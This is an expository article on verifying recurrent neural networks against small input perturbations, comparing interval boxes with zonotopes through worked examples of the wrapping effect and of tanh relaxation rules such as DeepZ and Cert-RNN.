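# Verifying recurrent neural networks with zonotopes instead of boxes

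## What is being certified: recurrent networks, perturbations and bounds

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a sound recording, one piece at a time, and carries a vector of numbers from each piece to the next. As with other neural networks, its prediction can change when someone alters the input too slightly for a person to notice. Robustness verification tries to prove, for one network and one input at a time, that no alteration up to a stated size changes the predicted class. Many verifiers do this with an enclosure, a simple geometric shape that contains every value the network could reach. The simplest shape is a box, which gives each variable its own interval. A zonotope also records how the variables depend on one another, but takes more computation.

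The first verifiers were for feedforward networks, which have no recurrent loop. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extended the guarantees to recurrent networks, and *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) introduced zonotopes.

### The networks

Each piece of the sequence is a frame. A frame can be a word embedding (a list of perhaps 100 numbers that stands for a word), a strip of an image, or a vector of sound energies. The vector that the network carries from one time step to the next is its hidden state. Write x(t) for the frame at step t and h(t) for the hidden state after it. The plainest recurrent network, usually called a vanilla RNN, computes

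h(t) = tanh(W_h h(t−1) + W_x x(t) + b).

The matrix W_x weights the new frame, W_h weights the old hidden state, and b is a constant vector. The sum inside the brackets is the pre-activation, and tanh maps each of its components to a value between −1 and 1. The first hidden state, h(0), is usually all zeros. After the last step T, a final weighted sum, y = W_y h(T) + b_y, gives a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. W_h, W_x and b are the same at every step, so a network with 32 hidden units that reads a 23-word film review applies the same 32-by-32 matrix W_h 23 times.

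A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries a second vector as well, the cell state c(t). Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, write its update as follows, where σ is the sigmoid function (which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1), ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component, and [h(t−1), x(t)] is the old hidden state and the new frame joined into one vector:

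- Forget gate: f(t) = σ(W_f [h(t−1), x(t)] + b_f). This sets the fraction of each component of the old cell state that survives.
- Input gate: i(t) = σ(W_i [h(t−1), x(t)] + b_i). This sets how much new content enters.
- Candidate: g(t) = tanh(W_g [h(t−1), x(t)] + b_g). This is the new content itself.
- Cell state: c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t). What survives of the old, plus what enters of the new.
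- Output gate: o(t) = σ(W_o [h(t−1), x(t)] + b_o). This sets how much of the cell state shows in the hidden state.
- Hidden state: h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh(c(t)).

LSTMs are harder to verify than vanilla RNNs because they multiply uncertain values together. In a vanilla RNN, every nonlinear step is a function of one number, so the verifier can bound its curve between two straight lines. An LSTM multiplies a sigmoid by a tanh, or a sigmoid by an old cell value. Both factors are uncertain, so the verifier has to bound a curved surface with planes. Gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, raise the same difficulty.

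### The perturbations

Nearly all the work on recurrent verifiers uses ℓ∞ perturbations. In an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε, each coordinate of a frame may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. The perturbed version of a frame x(t) can therefore be any vector between x(t) − ε and x(t) + ε, coordinate by coordinate.

Which frames may move is a separate choice, and papers make it differently. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, set out the two versions formally:

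- One frame: the attacker picks any single time step t and moves x(t) by at most ε per coordinate. All other frames keep their original values.
- All frames: the attacker moves every frame at once, each by at most ε per coordinate.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the one-frame set is a proper subset of the all-frame set. A certificate for all frames therefore covers the one-frame case, but a one-frame certificate may not cover the all-frame case. Suppose a network reads two frames of one number each, and the correct class leads its rival by 1 + d1 + d2, where d1 and d2 are the shifts in the two frames. An attacker who can change only one frame must shift it by −1 to erase the lead, whereas an attacker who can change both needs to shift each by only −0.5.

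Both Ko and colleagues and Du and colleagues justify the one-frame set on the grounds that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed changes as few words as possible. Zhang and colleagues reply that practical text attacks such as DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack keep changing words until the prediction flips. Their argument seems stronger for text, at least when the aim is a security guarantee. One-frame radii are still useful for showing which word or pen stroke a prediction depends on. Zhang and colleagues class POPQORN, Ko and colleagues' method, as a one-frame method, which is too narrow. Its derivation and its tests on MNIST images (handwritten digits) let every frame vary, while its tests on pen strokes and on questions vary one frame at a time. Radii from two papers are comparable only if both papers let the same frames vary.

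For text, the perturbation acts on the word embeddings, so a certificate generally doesn't cover replacing a word with a synonym. A substitution jumps from one embedding to another, often far outside the ε-range, and almost every point inside that range corresponds to no word. Du and colleagues, for example, represent words by 100 coordinates, and for words missing from the embedding table they draw each coordinate at random between −0.1 and 0.1. On film reviews, the average radius they certify for a vanilla RNN is 0.0207, and two vectors drawn this way will practically never agree to within 0.0207 in all 100 coordinates. A guarantee about swapped words needs a different perturbation set, which is the subject of *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019). The ε-range suits images and sound better, because a slightly changed pixel is still a valid pixel. In *Scalable Polyhedral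 Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) perturb the raw speech signal and carry the uncertainty through the audio preprocessing before it reaches the LSTM.

### Enclosures, and what they prove

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The usual robustness check, as stated in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), is whether the smallest margin over all perturbed inputs and all rivals is above zero. Finding that minimum exactly is NP-hard. Complete verifiers find it, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers, which include boxes and zonotopes used on their own, instead compute a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum.

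The verifier follows the same procedure for either shape. It first encloses the perturbed frames. It then computes an enclosure of h(t) from the enclosures of h(t−1) and x(t). For each operation, it uses a rule, called an abstract transformer, that turns an enclosure of the inputs into an enclosure of the outputs. It repeats this up to h(T), passes the last enclosure through the output layer, and computes a lower bound on each margin from the result.

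An enclosure is sound if it contains every value the network can produce. If the enclosure of h(t−1) is sound and the transformers preserve soundness, the enclosure of h(t) is sound too. A positive lower bound on every margin over the final enclosure therefore proves that every margin is positive for every perturbed input, including the infinitely many untested ones. On a computer, the proof also requires control of rounding errors, which Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, achieve by running their verifier on an interval-arithmetic library in C++.

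A failed check is inconclusive, because a sound enclosure usually contains points that no input produces, and the negative margin may occur at one of them. The verifier in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) therefore returns only "Verified" or "Unknown". In the paper's made-up example, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and the best rival at most 0.21, so the check fails. The verifier then splits the range of a single hidden unit at zero and bounds the two halves separately. Both halves pass, which shows that the input is robust and the first enclosure was too loose. A sound enclosure is tight if it contains little besides the reachable values. Boxes and zonotopes can both be sound, so the comparison between them is about tightness and the amount of computation they need.

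One of the two measures of tightness used throughout the experiments is the certified radius of an input, the largest ε for which the verifier proves that the prediction stays the same. Verifiers find it by bisection, raising ε after a success and lowering it after a failure. Du and colleagues start at 0.5 and halve the step until it is about 0.0001. In the one-frame setting, they repeat the search for every frame and keep the smallest radius.

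A certified radius is a lower bound on the true robust radius, while attacks supply an upper bound, and the two can be far apart. For a vanilla RNN with 32 hidden units that reads MNIST digits in four frames, Ko and colleagues certify an average radius of 0.0190, while the attack they ran succeeds at an average radius of 0.2561. The true average lies between these values, which differ by a factor of about thirteen. We can't tell from these two numbers alone how much of the gap comes from loose bounds and how much from a weak attack.

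Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the verifier proves robust at a given ε. Papers differ in which inputs they count. Zhang and colleagues count the whole test set, so their figure cannot exceed the network's ordinary accuracy. Du and colleagues draw 1,000 inputs that the network already classifies correctly, so their curves start from 100% at ε = 0.

### Boxes and their arithmetic

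A box has a centre vector c and a radius vector r, and confines variable i to the interval from c_i − r_i to c_i + r_i. It records no relation between variables. A weighted sum Wx + b moves the centre to Wc + b and turns the radius into |W|r, where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The sum is largest when each input with a positive weight is at its upper end and each input with a negative weight is at its lower end, so both kinds of weight widen the interval. If x1 and x2 each have radius 0.1, then 2x1 − 3x2 has radius 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Tanh and sigmoid only increase, so the verifier applies them to the two ends of the interval. A weighted sum takes two matrix multiplications, one with W and one with |W|, so boxes need about the least computation of any enclosure.

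For one weighted sum of independent inputs, each output interval is exact. The intervals can become too wide when a later operation combines two outputs that depend on the same input. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x − x by subtracting [−1, 1] from [−1, 1]. This gives [−2, 2], although the answer is 0 for every x. The interval [−2, 2] is correct for the difference of two unrelated variables, but a box cannot represent that these two are the same. Krukowski and colleagues give a longer example, in which x, y and z each lie between −1 and 1, and 1 + x + 2y is added to 1 − x − 2y + z. Interval arithmetic gives [−5, 9]. The x and y terms cancel, so the true range is that of 2 + z, which is [1, 3].

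Networks often subtract quantities computed from the same input. Suppose a first layer W1 copies x into two hidden units and a second layer W2 subtracts one from the other. For any two linear layers, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares the tightest possible box, with radius |W2 W1|ε, to the box from layer-by-layer propagation, with radius |W2||W1|ε. In the copying example, these radii are 0 and 2ε. The final margin is also a difference of two scores computed from the same hidden state, but a verifier can avoid part of the loss of precision there by subtracting the two rows of W_y before applying the box rule. The hidden states have no equally simple fix, because a tanh is applied between one weighted sum and the next.

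### Why recurrence makes it worse

In a vanilla RNN, the verifier computes the box around h(t) from the box around h(t−1). Before the tanh, the new radius is |W_h| times the old one, plus |W_x|ε if the current frame may be perturbed. Any slack in the old box is therefore multiplied by |W_h| at this step, and what carries over is multiplied again at the next.

A network with two hidden units shows how loose box bounds can become. Suppose both rows of W_h are (0.6, −0.6), so that each unit receives 0.6 times the difference between the two old values. Suppose also that the perturbation of the first frame leaves each component of h(1) anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and that the later frames and b contribute nothing. At step 2 both units receive the same number, so they hold equal values. Their difference is then zero, so the hidden state is exactly zero from step 3 onwards, whatever the perturbation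 was. The boxes keep growing, however, because both rows of |W_h| are (0.6, 0.6) and each step multiplies the radius by 1.2 before the tanh. The radius is 0.119 at step 2, 0.142 at step 3 and 0.169 at step 4, and it keeps rising towards about 0.66.

Numerical analysts call this growth from redrawing a box at every step the wrapping effect. Krukowski and colleagues quantify it for random linear maps that preserve length. With n variables, each new box multiplies the radius by about √(2n/π), which is 4.5 for n = 32. After four such maps, the radius of a unit box has grown to roughly 415, while the tightest box around the true set still has a radius of about 4.5. Their theorem leaves out the tanh, which keeps every hidden unit of a vanilla RNN between −1 and 1. Even with that limit, a verifier can rarely prove anything from a box that fills most of the range.

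In the two-unit example, a zonotope would do much better, because both units would carry the same coefficients for the original perturbation and the subtraction would cancel them. The result would still not be exactly zero, because a zonotope has to replace each tanh with a pair of straight lines, which introduces a new, separate error for each unit. These errors also go back through W_h at every later step.

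## A rotating hidden state, bounded by boxes and by zonotopes

Boxes and zonotopes are easiest to compare on a recurrence without the tanh. Such a recurrence computes only weighted sums, which a zonotope encloses exactly, so any gap between the two sets of bounds arises because a box does not represent the dependence between hidden units.

Let the hidden state have two units, u and v. Each step rotates the point (u, v) by 45 degrees about the origin and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9:

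new u = 0.636 (u − v)

new v = 0.636 (u + v)

The factor 0.636 is 0.9/√2. Suppose a perturbation of the first frame leaves u and v independently anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and the later frames and b contribute nothing.

### Eight steps with a box

At the start, the possible hidden states fill an upright square that extends 0.1 from its centre along each axis. One step scales the square by 0.9 and rotates it by 45°. An upright box around it has to reach its corners, so the box's radius is 0.1 × 0.9 × √2 = 0.127. The box rule gives the same radius, because each row of |W_h| is (0.636, 0.636), which sums to 1.273, and 0.1 × 1.273 = 0.127.

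No smaller box would be sound at this step, but the box has twice the area of the tilted square, and the verifier cannot mark the box's four empty corners as unreachable. At step 2 the true square is upright again, with radius 0.081. The verifier has rotated the whole box, including the empty corners, so it needs a radius of 0.162 to enclose the result.

The box radius keeps growing by a factor of 1.273 a step, reaching 0.1 × 1.273⁸ = 0.689 after eight steps. The true square has made one full turn by then, and its radius is 0.1 × 0.9⁸ = 0.043. The box is 16 times too wide in each direction, so the reachable states fill only 1/256 of its area. At step 10 the box radius would pass 1, the limit of a tanh unit's output.

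This is the wrapping effect in its simplest form. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* (Kühn, 1998) uses the same rotation without the shrinking. The true set then keeps its size, while the overestimate doubles every two steps. Kühn argues that this growth can be unrelated to whether the system is stable.

### The zonotope

A zonotope describes all the variables with one shared list of error terms. Formally, it is the set of all vectors

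c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ, with every eⱼ between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the centre, the numbers eⱼ are the error terms, and the vectors gⱼ are the generators. If the generators are the columns of a matrix G, the expression becomes c + Ge. Row k of G contains the coefficients of the error terms in variable k. Two variables can be correlated only if some error term appears in both.

Kühn builds a zonotope by first sweeping its centre forwards and backwards along one generator, which gives a line segment. Sweeping the segment along a second generator gives a parallelogram, and sweeping the parallelogram along a third gives a hexagon, as long as no two of the generators are parallel. A box is the special case in which every error term enters only one variable.

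To read off an interval for variable k, add up the absolute values in row k of G:

c_k − Σⱼ|G_kj| ≤ variable k ≤ c_k + Σⱼ|G_kj|.

The term G_kj eⱼ is at most |G_kj|, and it reaches that value when eⱼ is 1 or −1, whichever matches the sign of G_kj. The error terms vary independently, so all the terms can reach their maximum together, and the variable then reaches its upper bound. By the same argument, it can reach its lower bound. The intervals for all the variables therefore form the smallest box around the zonotope.

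That box can be much larger than the zonotope. Comba and Stolfi (1993), in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*, give the example

x = 10 + 2e₁ + e₂ − e₄

y = 20 − 3e₁ + e₃ + 4e₄.

The intervals are [6, 14] for x and [12, 28] for y. But x reaches 14 only if e₁ = 1 and e₄ = −1, and those values keep y between 12 and 14. The (x, y) pairs that the two formulas allow form an eight-sided region with an area of 64, half that of the rectangle the intervals define.

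A zonotope is sound only if, for every perturbed input, a single choice of the error terms reproduces all the variables at once. It is not enough for each variable's interval to contain the right values. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, call this requirement the fundamental invariant of the method. In interval arithmetic, a program can safely round each end of an interval outwards, but rounding a zonotope's coefficient in either direction changes the relation it records between two variables. The program therefore has to keep the rounded coefficient and add a new error term to cover the discrepancy.

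The program must also keep track of which error term is which. Comba and Stolfi warn against evaluating the same nonlinear subexpression twice, because each evaluation creates its own error term for what is really one error, and a later subtraction can't cancel the two.

### Weighted sums are exact

Take any point of the zonotope, c + Ge, and apply a weighted sum with matrix W and constant b:

W(c + Ge) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)e.

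The right-hand side has the form of a zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG. The equation holds for each choice of e, and e has the same range on both sides, so the new zonotope is exactly the image of the old one. Any number of such steps in a row is therefore exact too.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, state a stronger version. If some error terms are held at fixed values, the images are still exactly the points that the new zonotope allows for those values. So the zonotope preserves both the overall shape and the link between a particular input perturbation and its effect.

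In a recurrent network, the weighted sum combines the old hidden state and the new frame. If their generator matrices are G_h and G_x, and the frame's perturbation has its own error terms, the pre-activation has the generator matrix [W_h G_h, W_x G_x]. Each perturbed frame therefore adds columns, and over a long sequence these extra columns slow the computation.

A box verifier takes absolute values at every step, so in the rotating example it multiplies the original radii by |W_h|⁸. A zonotope verifier multiplies the signed matrices first and takes absolute values only when computing an interval, so the factor is |W_h⁸| instead.

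### The same eight steps with a zonotope

The starting square needs two error terms, one for each unit: u = 0.1e₁ and v = 0.1e₂. After one step,

u = 0.0636e₁ − 0.0636e₂

v = 0.0636e₁ + 0.0636e₂.

Both intervals have radius 0.127, the same as the box. The two enclosures give different bounds at step 2, when the network computes u − v and u + v. In u − v the e₁ terms cancel, and in u + v the e₂ terms cancel. After this step, u = −0.081e₂ and v = 0.081e₁.

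| Step | Box radius | u in the zonotope | v in the zonotope | Zonotope radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.1000e₁ | 0.1000e₂ | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.0636e₁ − 0.0636e₂ | 0.0636e₁ + 0.0636e₂ | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.162 | −0.0810e₂ | 0.0810e₁ | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.206 | −0.0515e₁ − 0.0515e₂ | 0.0515e₁ − 0.0515e₂ | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.262 | −0.0656e₁ | −0.0656e₂ | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.334 | −0.0418e₁ + 0.0418e₂ | −0.0418e₁ − 0.0418e₂ | 0.084 |
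| 6 | 0.425 | 0.0531e₂ | −0.0531e₁ | 0.053 |
| 7 | 0.541 | 0.0338e₁ + 0.0338e₂ | −0.0338e₁ + 0.0338e₂ | 0.068 |
| 8 | 0.689 | 0.0430e₁ | 0.0430e₂ | 0.043 |

The zonotope radius rises at odd steps because the square is standing on a corner at those steps, and an interval has to extend to the corners. The zonotope itself matches the true square exactly at every step. A verifier could also get exact bounds by tracking the four corners of the starting square, because a weighted sum maps corners to corners. But a box over d independent units has 2^d corners, and a zonotope can describe it with only d generators.

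### When the gap is large

The size of the gap depends on the signs in W_h. If all its entries were positive or zero, |W_h| would equal W_h, and the box would bound each unit in this kind of example as tightly as the zonotope does. With mixed signs, the long-run growth factor per step is the spectral radius (the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue) of W_h for the true widths and of |W_h| for the box widths. For the rotating state, these factors are 0.9 and 1.273.

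Interval bounds on a recurrence can grow much wider than the range its outputs actually cover. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) studies a digital filter that computes each output from a slightly uncertain input and the last two outputs, with weights 1.8 and −0.9 on those outputs. In simulation the output settles near 14. The spectral radius is 0.949 for the filter's matrix and 2.208 for the matrix of its entries' absolute values. The interval computed for the output is 117 wide at step 10, more than 300,000 wide at step 20, and about 10³³ wide at step 100.

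*The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2009) applies zonotopes to a similar filter. At each step the filter takes a new input anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is close to a linear recurrent network with every frame perturbed. The true output stays between −1.09 and 2.75. Box bounds diverge, but zonotope bounds stay very close to the exact range when the program follows the filter step by step.

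Ghorbal and colleagues also try general polyhedra, which can have any flat faces and so can also represent linear relations. Polyhedra give the exact range for this filter. For a larger filter, which computes each output from eight earlier steps, they gave up on polyhedra after 24 hours, while zonotopes took about half a second to find one interval valid for all time. That interval, [−3.81, 4.81], was loose, since the true range lies within [−0.20, 1.20]. Most recurrent verifiers work with sequences of known length and don't need a bound for all time, so the step-by-step result is more relevant to them.

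Zonotopes have a less clear advantage in Revol's experiments with larger matrices. Revol compares boxes, several methods that rotate the box to fit the matrix, and affine arithmetic, an older name for the zonotope calculation. With 10 variables, affine arithmetic kept the bounds from diverging, while the bounds from boxes and rotated boxes all diverged after 30 or 40 steps. But affine arithmetic took about 8 seconds, compared with 0.009 for plain boxes. With 100 variables, it took over 70 seconds, compared with about 0.015, and its bounds eventually diverged too. Rounding seems the most likely cause of the divergence, because the weighted sums would lose nothing in exact arithmetic. The general-purpose software probably accounts for part of the slowness, since the extra matrix products alone would not make the calculation several thousand times slower.

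The method that performed best in Revol's tests raises the matrix to a power k, chosen so that the absolute values of the result have a spectral radius below 1, and then bounds only every k-th state. The bounds converge, and the method is faster than plain boxes. Revol calls it ad hoc, and it has no direct equivalent in a vanilla RNN, because the tanh between every two weighted sums prevents the verifier from multiplying the matrices together in advance.

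### The margin as one expression

Correlation matters once more at the end, when the verifier compares the class scores. Suppose the correct class scores 1 + 0.5e and its rival 0.4 + 0.5e, with the same error term e. The separate intervals are [0.5, 1.5] and [−0.1, 0.9]. They overlap, so a verifier that compares the lowest correct score with the highest rival score can't certify the input. But the correct score is at its lowest when e = −1, and the rival's is then at its lowest as well. Subtracting first gives

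(1 + 0.5e) − (0.4 + 0.5e) = 0.6

for every e, and the input is robust.

In general, if the centres of the two scores are c_a and c_b and their coefficients are aⱼ and bⱼ, the margin is itself a one-variable zonotope, whose lower bound is

c_a − c_b − Σⱼ|aⱼ − bⱼ|.

Comparing separate intervals gives a lower bound of c_a − c_b − Σⱼ(|aⱼ| + |bⱼ|), which is never higher than the zonotope bound, since |aⱼ − bⱼ| is at most |aⱼ| + |bⱼ|. The two bounds are equal only if no error term moves both scores in the same direction.

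Subtracting the two rows of W_y first only partly helps a box verifier. If the scores are 1 + u and 0.4 + v, with u = v = 0.5e, the box bounds u and v separately, each between −0.5 and 0.5. Its lower bound on the score difference, 0.6 + u − v, is therefore −0.4, whereas the zonotope still gives 0.6.

The algorithm that Du and colleagues published compares a separate interval for each score, so its final step discards the correlation tracked through the network. Zhang and colleagues instead bound the difference between scores. If Du and colleagues' code follows their published algorithm, some of their certified radii are probably smaller than the same zonotopes could support. Bounding the difference requires only one subtraction of coefficients for each rival class.

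The subtraction works only if the program matches up the error terms. When Athavale and colleagues bound the difference between two runs of one network on different inputs, they insert columns of zeros so that the same column stands for the same error term in every zonotope. Without that alignment, their bound would be no tighter than if they subtracted two unrelated zonotopes.

### What a zonotope cannot record

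Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so if it contains c + Ge, it also contains c − Ge. Many sets that arise in verification are not symmetric. After one step of the rotating example, the true set is a square standing on a corner. If a verifier splits the range of u at zero, as Lin and Hong's refinement does with a hidden unit, the half where u is positive is a triangle, and no triangle is a zonotope. The verifier must either keep some points that it has already ruled out or store the condition on u separately. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010) stores the extra conditions in another enclosure, such as a box or a polyhedron, and combines it with the zonotope.

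A zonotope also represents only linear dependence. Let x = e₁, where e₁ ranges from −1 to 1. Then x completely determines x², but the best linear approximation to x² over this range is the constant 0.5, with an error of up to 0.5 in either direction. The zonotope for x² is therefore 0.5 + 0.5e₂, where e₂ is a new error term unrelated to x. The zonotope for x and x² together is a rectangle, so it is no tighter than a box.

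The loss is smaller on a shorter range. If x lies between 0 and 1, so that x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁, the best line is x − 0.125, and its error is at most 0.125. The result, x² = 0.375 + 0.5e₁ + 0.125e₂, keeps most of the dependence on x. Halving the width of the range cuts the new error to a quarter. Comba and Stolfi find this quadratic behaviour for smooth operations in general, and it is one reason zonotopes do best on small perturbations. However, later steps treat the new error as independent, although it is a function of e₁. A tanh causes the same kind of loss at every unit and every time step.

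### Where the method comes from

Ramon E. Moore made interval arithmetic into a field of study in the 1960s. According to *Interval analysis* (2000), Moore's first book grew out of a doctoral thesis and dealt mainly with initial value problems, where the task is to follow a differential equation's solution from a given starting point. A program solves these in small time steps, computing each enclosure from the previous one, much as a recurrent verifier does. The wrapping effect therefore appeared almost at once, and by 1965 Moore was proposing changes of coordinates to slow it. Kühn writes that interval methods gained a bad reputation for exponential overestimation on such problems.

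Comba and Stolfi introduced affine arithmetic in 1993 for computer graphics. One task was to find which cells of a grid a curve passes through. A program can discard a cell if it proves that the curve's equation has no zero there, which is much like proving that a margin stays positive. Their test curve passed through 66 cells. Interval arithmetic needed 847 evaluations and wrongly kept 180 empty cells, while affine arithmetic needed 451 evaluations and wrongly kept 4. They described the joint range of several variables as a symmetric polytope, the projection of a higher-dimensional cube. Stolfi and de Figueiredo later used the geometric name for this shape, zonotope.

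Kühn also arrived at zonotopes in 1998, working from geometry to address the wrapping effect, and knew of no earlier use of them in numerical analysis. By 2005 researchers in control theory were using them for reachability analysis, which computes every state that an uncertain system can enter. Taylor1+, a 2009 system by Ghorbal and colleagues, implements a zonotope abstract domain that Goubault and Putot had defined in earlier papers. An abstract domain is a family of enclosures with a sound rule for each operation in a computer program. The theory behind such domains, abstract interpretation, is used to prove facts about all possible runs of a program at once.

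In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) treated neural networks as programs and applied abstract interpretation to them. They defined abstract transformers for fully connected and convolutional layers and used zonotopes as one of their enclosures. Their networks were feedforward, and Du and colleagues propagated zonotopes through recurrent networks three years later.

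## A two-unit tanh network, worked from input to output

A zonotope can represent a weighted sum exactly, so in a vanilla RNN all of the over-approximation comes from the tanh. Du and colleagues illustrate their rule for tanh on a network small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes. One of its pre-activations is −2 + 2e₂, which ranges over [−4, 0]. This interval is convenient for deriving the rule and comparing it with an earlier one.

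### Two parallel lines around the curve

Suppose the zonotope gives the pre-activation x of some hidden unit the range [l, u]. The verifier picks a slope a and finds two lines with that slope, one below the tanh curve and one above it:

ax + C1 ≤ tanh(x) ≤ ax + C2 for every x between l and u.

The line halfway between them is ax + (C1 + C2)/2, and tanh(x) is never further from it than (C2 − C1)/2. For every x in the range, therefore,

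tanh(x) = ax + (C1 + C2)/2 + ((C2 − C1)/2) e_new

for some value of e_new between −1 and 1. The verifier now replaces x by its expression in the old error terms. This multiplies the old centre and all the old coefficients by a, adds the midpoint of the two intercepts to the centre, and gives the unit a new error equal to half the distance between the intercepts.

The result is sound because, for any perturbed input, some values of the old error terms reproduce x, and e_new can then be set to make up the difference between tanh(x) and the middle line. Any slope a works if the lines ax + C1 and ax + C2 bound tanh(x) from below and above on the interval. For a given slope, the tightest C1 and C2 are the smallest and largest values of tanh(x) − ax on the interval. These occur either at an end of the interval or where the slope of the curve, 1 − tanh²(x), equals a.

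On a graph of tanh(x) against x, the two lines and the vertical lines at the ends of the interval form a parallelogram. Its area is the width of the interval times twice the new error, so the parallelogram with the smallest area also has the smallest new error. Stolfi and de Figueiredo treat the size of the new error as a measure of the information an operation loses.

### Two choices of slope

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced DeepZ, a zonotope verifier for feedforward networks. DeepZ takes the slope of the curve at each end of the interval and uses the smaller of the two. The lower line then passes through the curve's lowest point, at l, and the upper line through its highest point, at u. The new error is

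½ (tanh(u) − tanh(l) − a(u − l)).

On [−4, 0], the slope of tanh is only 0.0013 at the left end, so the two lines are almost horizontal. The vertical gap between them is nearly the difference between the highest and lowest values of tanh on this interval, and the new error is 0.497.

Cert-RNN, Du and colleagues' verifier, uses the slope of the chord, the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve:

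a = (tanh(u) − tanh(l)) / (u − l).

It then shifts one line with this slope up and another down until each touches the curve. If a point of tangency falls outside the interval, the line goes through the nearer end of the curve instead. On [−4, 0] the slope is 0.9993/4 = 0.2498, which the tanh curve has at x = ±1.317. The lower line touches the curve at x = −1.317, so C1 = −0.866 + 0.2498 × 1.317 = −0.537. The other point, x = 1.317, is outside the interval, so the upper line passes through the curve's right end, (0, 0), and C2 = 0. The new error is 0.537/2 = 0.2685, little more than half of DeepZ's.

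A box also fits this scheme, as the case with slope zero. Applied to −2 + 2e₂, the three slopes give:

| Rule | Slope | New error | Result for tanh(−2 + 2e₂) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | 0.4997 | −0.4997 + 0.4997e₃ | [−0.999, 0] |
| DeepZ | 0.0013 | 0.4970 | −0.4997 + 0.0027e₂ + 0.4970e₃ | [−0.999, 0] |
| Cert-RNN | 0.2498 | 0.2685 | −0.7682 + 0.4997e₂ + 0.2685e₃ | [−1.536, 0] |

The true range is [tanh(−4), 0], or about [−0.999, 0]. DeepZ gives exactly this range, but Cert-RNN gives a lower bound of −1.54, which is outside tanh's range of (−1, 1).

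### A smaller new error is not a smaller range

The half-width of the output range is the sum of two parts. The first, the slope times the half-width of the input range, comes from the old error terms, and the second is the new error. Raising the slope increases the first part and, up to a point, reduces the second.

As the slope rises from zero to DeepZ's value, the first part grows by exactly as much as the new error shrinks, so every slope up to that value gives the true range. DeepZ uses the largest of these slopes, which has the smallest new error. Above that value, the new error shrinks more slowly than the first part grows, so the range widens. On [−4, 0], moving from DeepZ's slope to the chord's adds 0.497 to the first part but reduces the new error by only 0.2285.

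Cert-RNN's result has a wider range but keeps more of the correlation between hidden units. Most of its uncertainty is still in e₂, while DeepZ has moved almost all of it into e₃. A later weighted sum can cancel the e₂ term against another hidden unit's e₂ term, but it can't cancel the e₃ term because no other unit contains e₃ yet.

Singh and colleagues prove that their slope gives the smallest area among parallelograms whose output range is exact. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, drop that condition and say that the same slope gives the smallest new error. The values 0.497 and 0.2685 above contradict their claim.

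Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, distinguish the two aims by their traditional names. "Min-Range" approximation gives the exact range, and for tanh it has the same slope as DeepZ. "Chebyshev" approximation is meant to minimize the maximum error, and their formula for it uses the chord. They note that the chord does not generally achieve this when both points of tangency lie inside the interval, which can happen for tanh when the interval contains zero. On [−2, 2], for example, the chord has slope 0.482 and a new error of 0.283, while a slope of about 0.582 reduces the new error to 0.199. The best slope has no simple formula in this case, and Rump and Kashiwagi judge that finding it takes considerable effort. Cert-RNN's rule therefore does not always give the smallest new error either, although its error on [−2, 2] is still far below DeepZ's 0.823.

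Du and colleagues formulate their problem as minimising the new error, but they concede in their discussion that the best approximation would give the output zonotope with the smallest range. If they mean the range after a single tanh, this seems too strong, since a box already achieves the smallest range there. Verification requires a tight range for the final margin, which neither the range nor the new error at one hidden unit determines.

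The chord looks like the better default for small perturbations. Over a short interval on one side of zero, the tanh curve is close to a parabola, and for a parabola the chord's new error is exactly a quarter of DeepZ's. On [0.4, 0.6], the new error is 0.0018 for the chord and 0.0074 for DeepZ. The chord's range there is 0.0036 wider than the true range, which has a width of 0.157. *From Points to Sets* (2026) still uses the chord slope to pass zonotopes through tanh layers.

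Even so, neither rule always gives the tighter final result. *DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package*, from INTLAB, a Matlab toolbox for guaranteed computation, includes a counterexample with two operations in a row. For sin(x − x²) with x between 0.5 and 0.6, the Min-Range rule gives [0.2377, 0.2475], while the Chebyshev rule gives the wider interval [0.2377, 0.2499].

### The same rule for the sigmoid

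An LSTM's gates use the sigmoid, which is a shifted and rescaled tanh:

σ(x) = ½ + ½ tanh(x/2).

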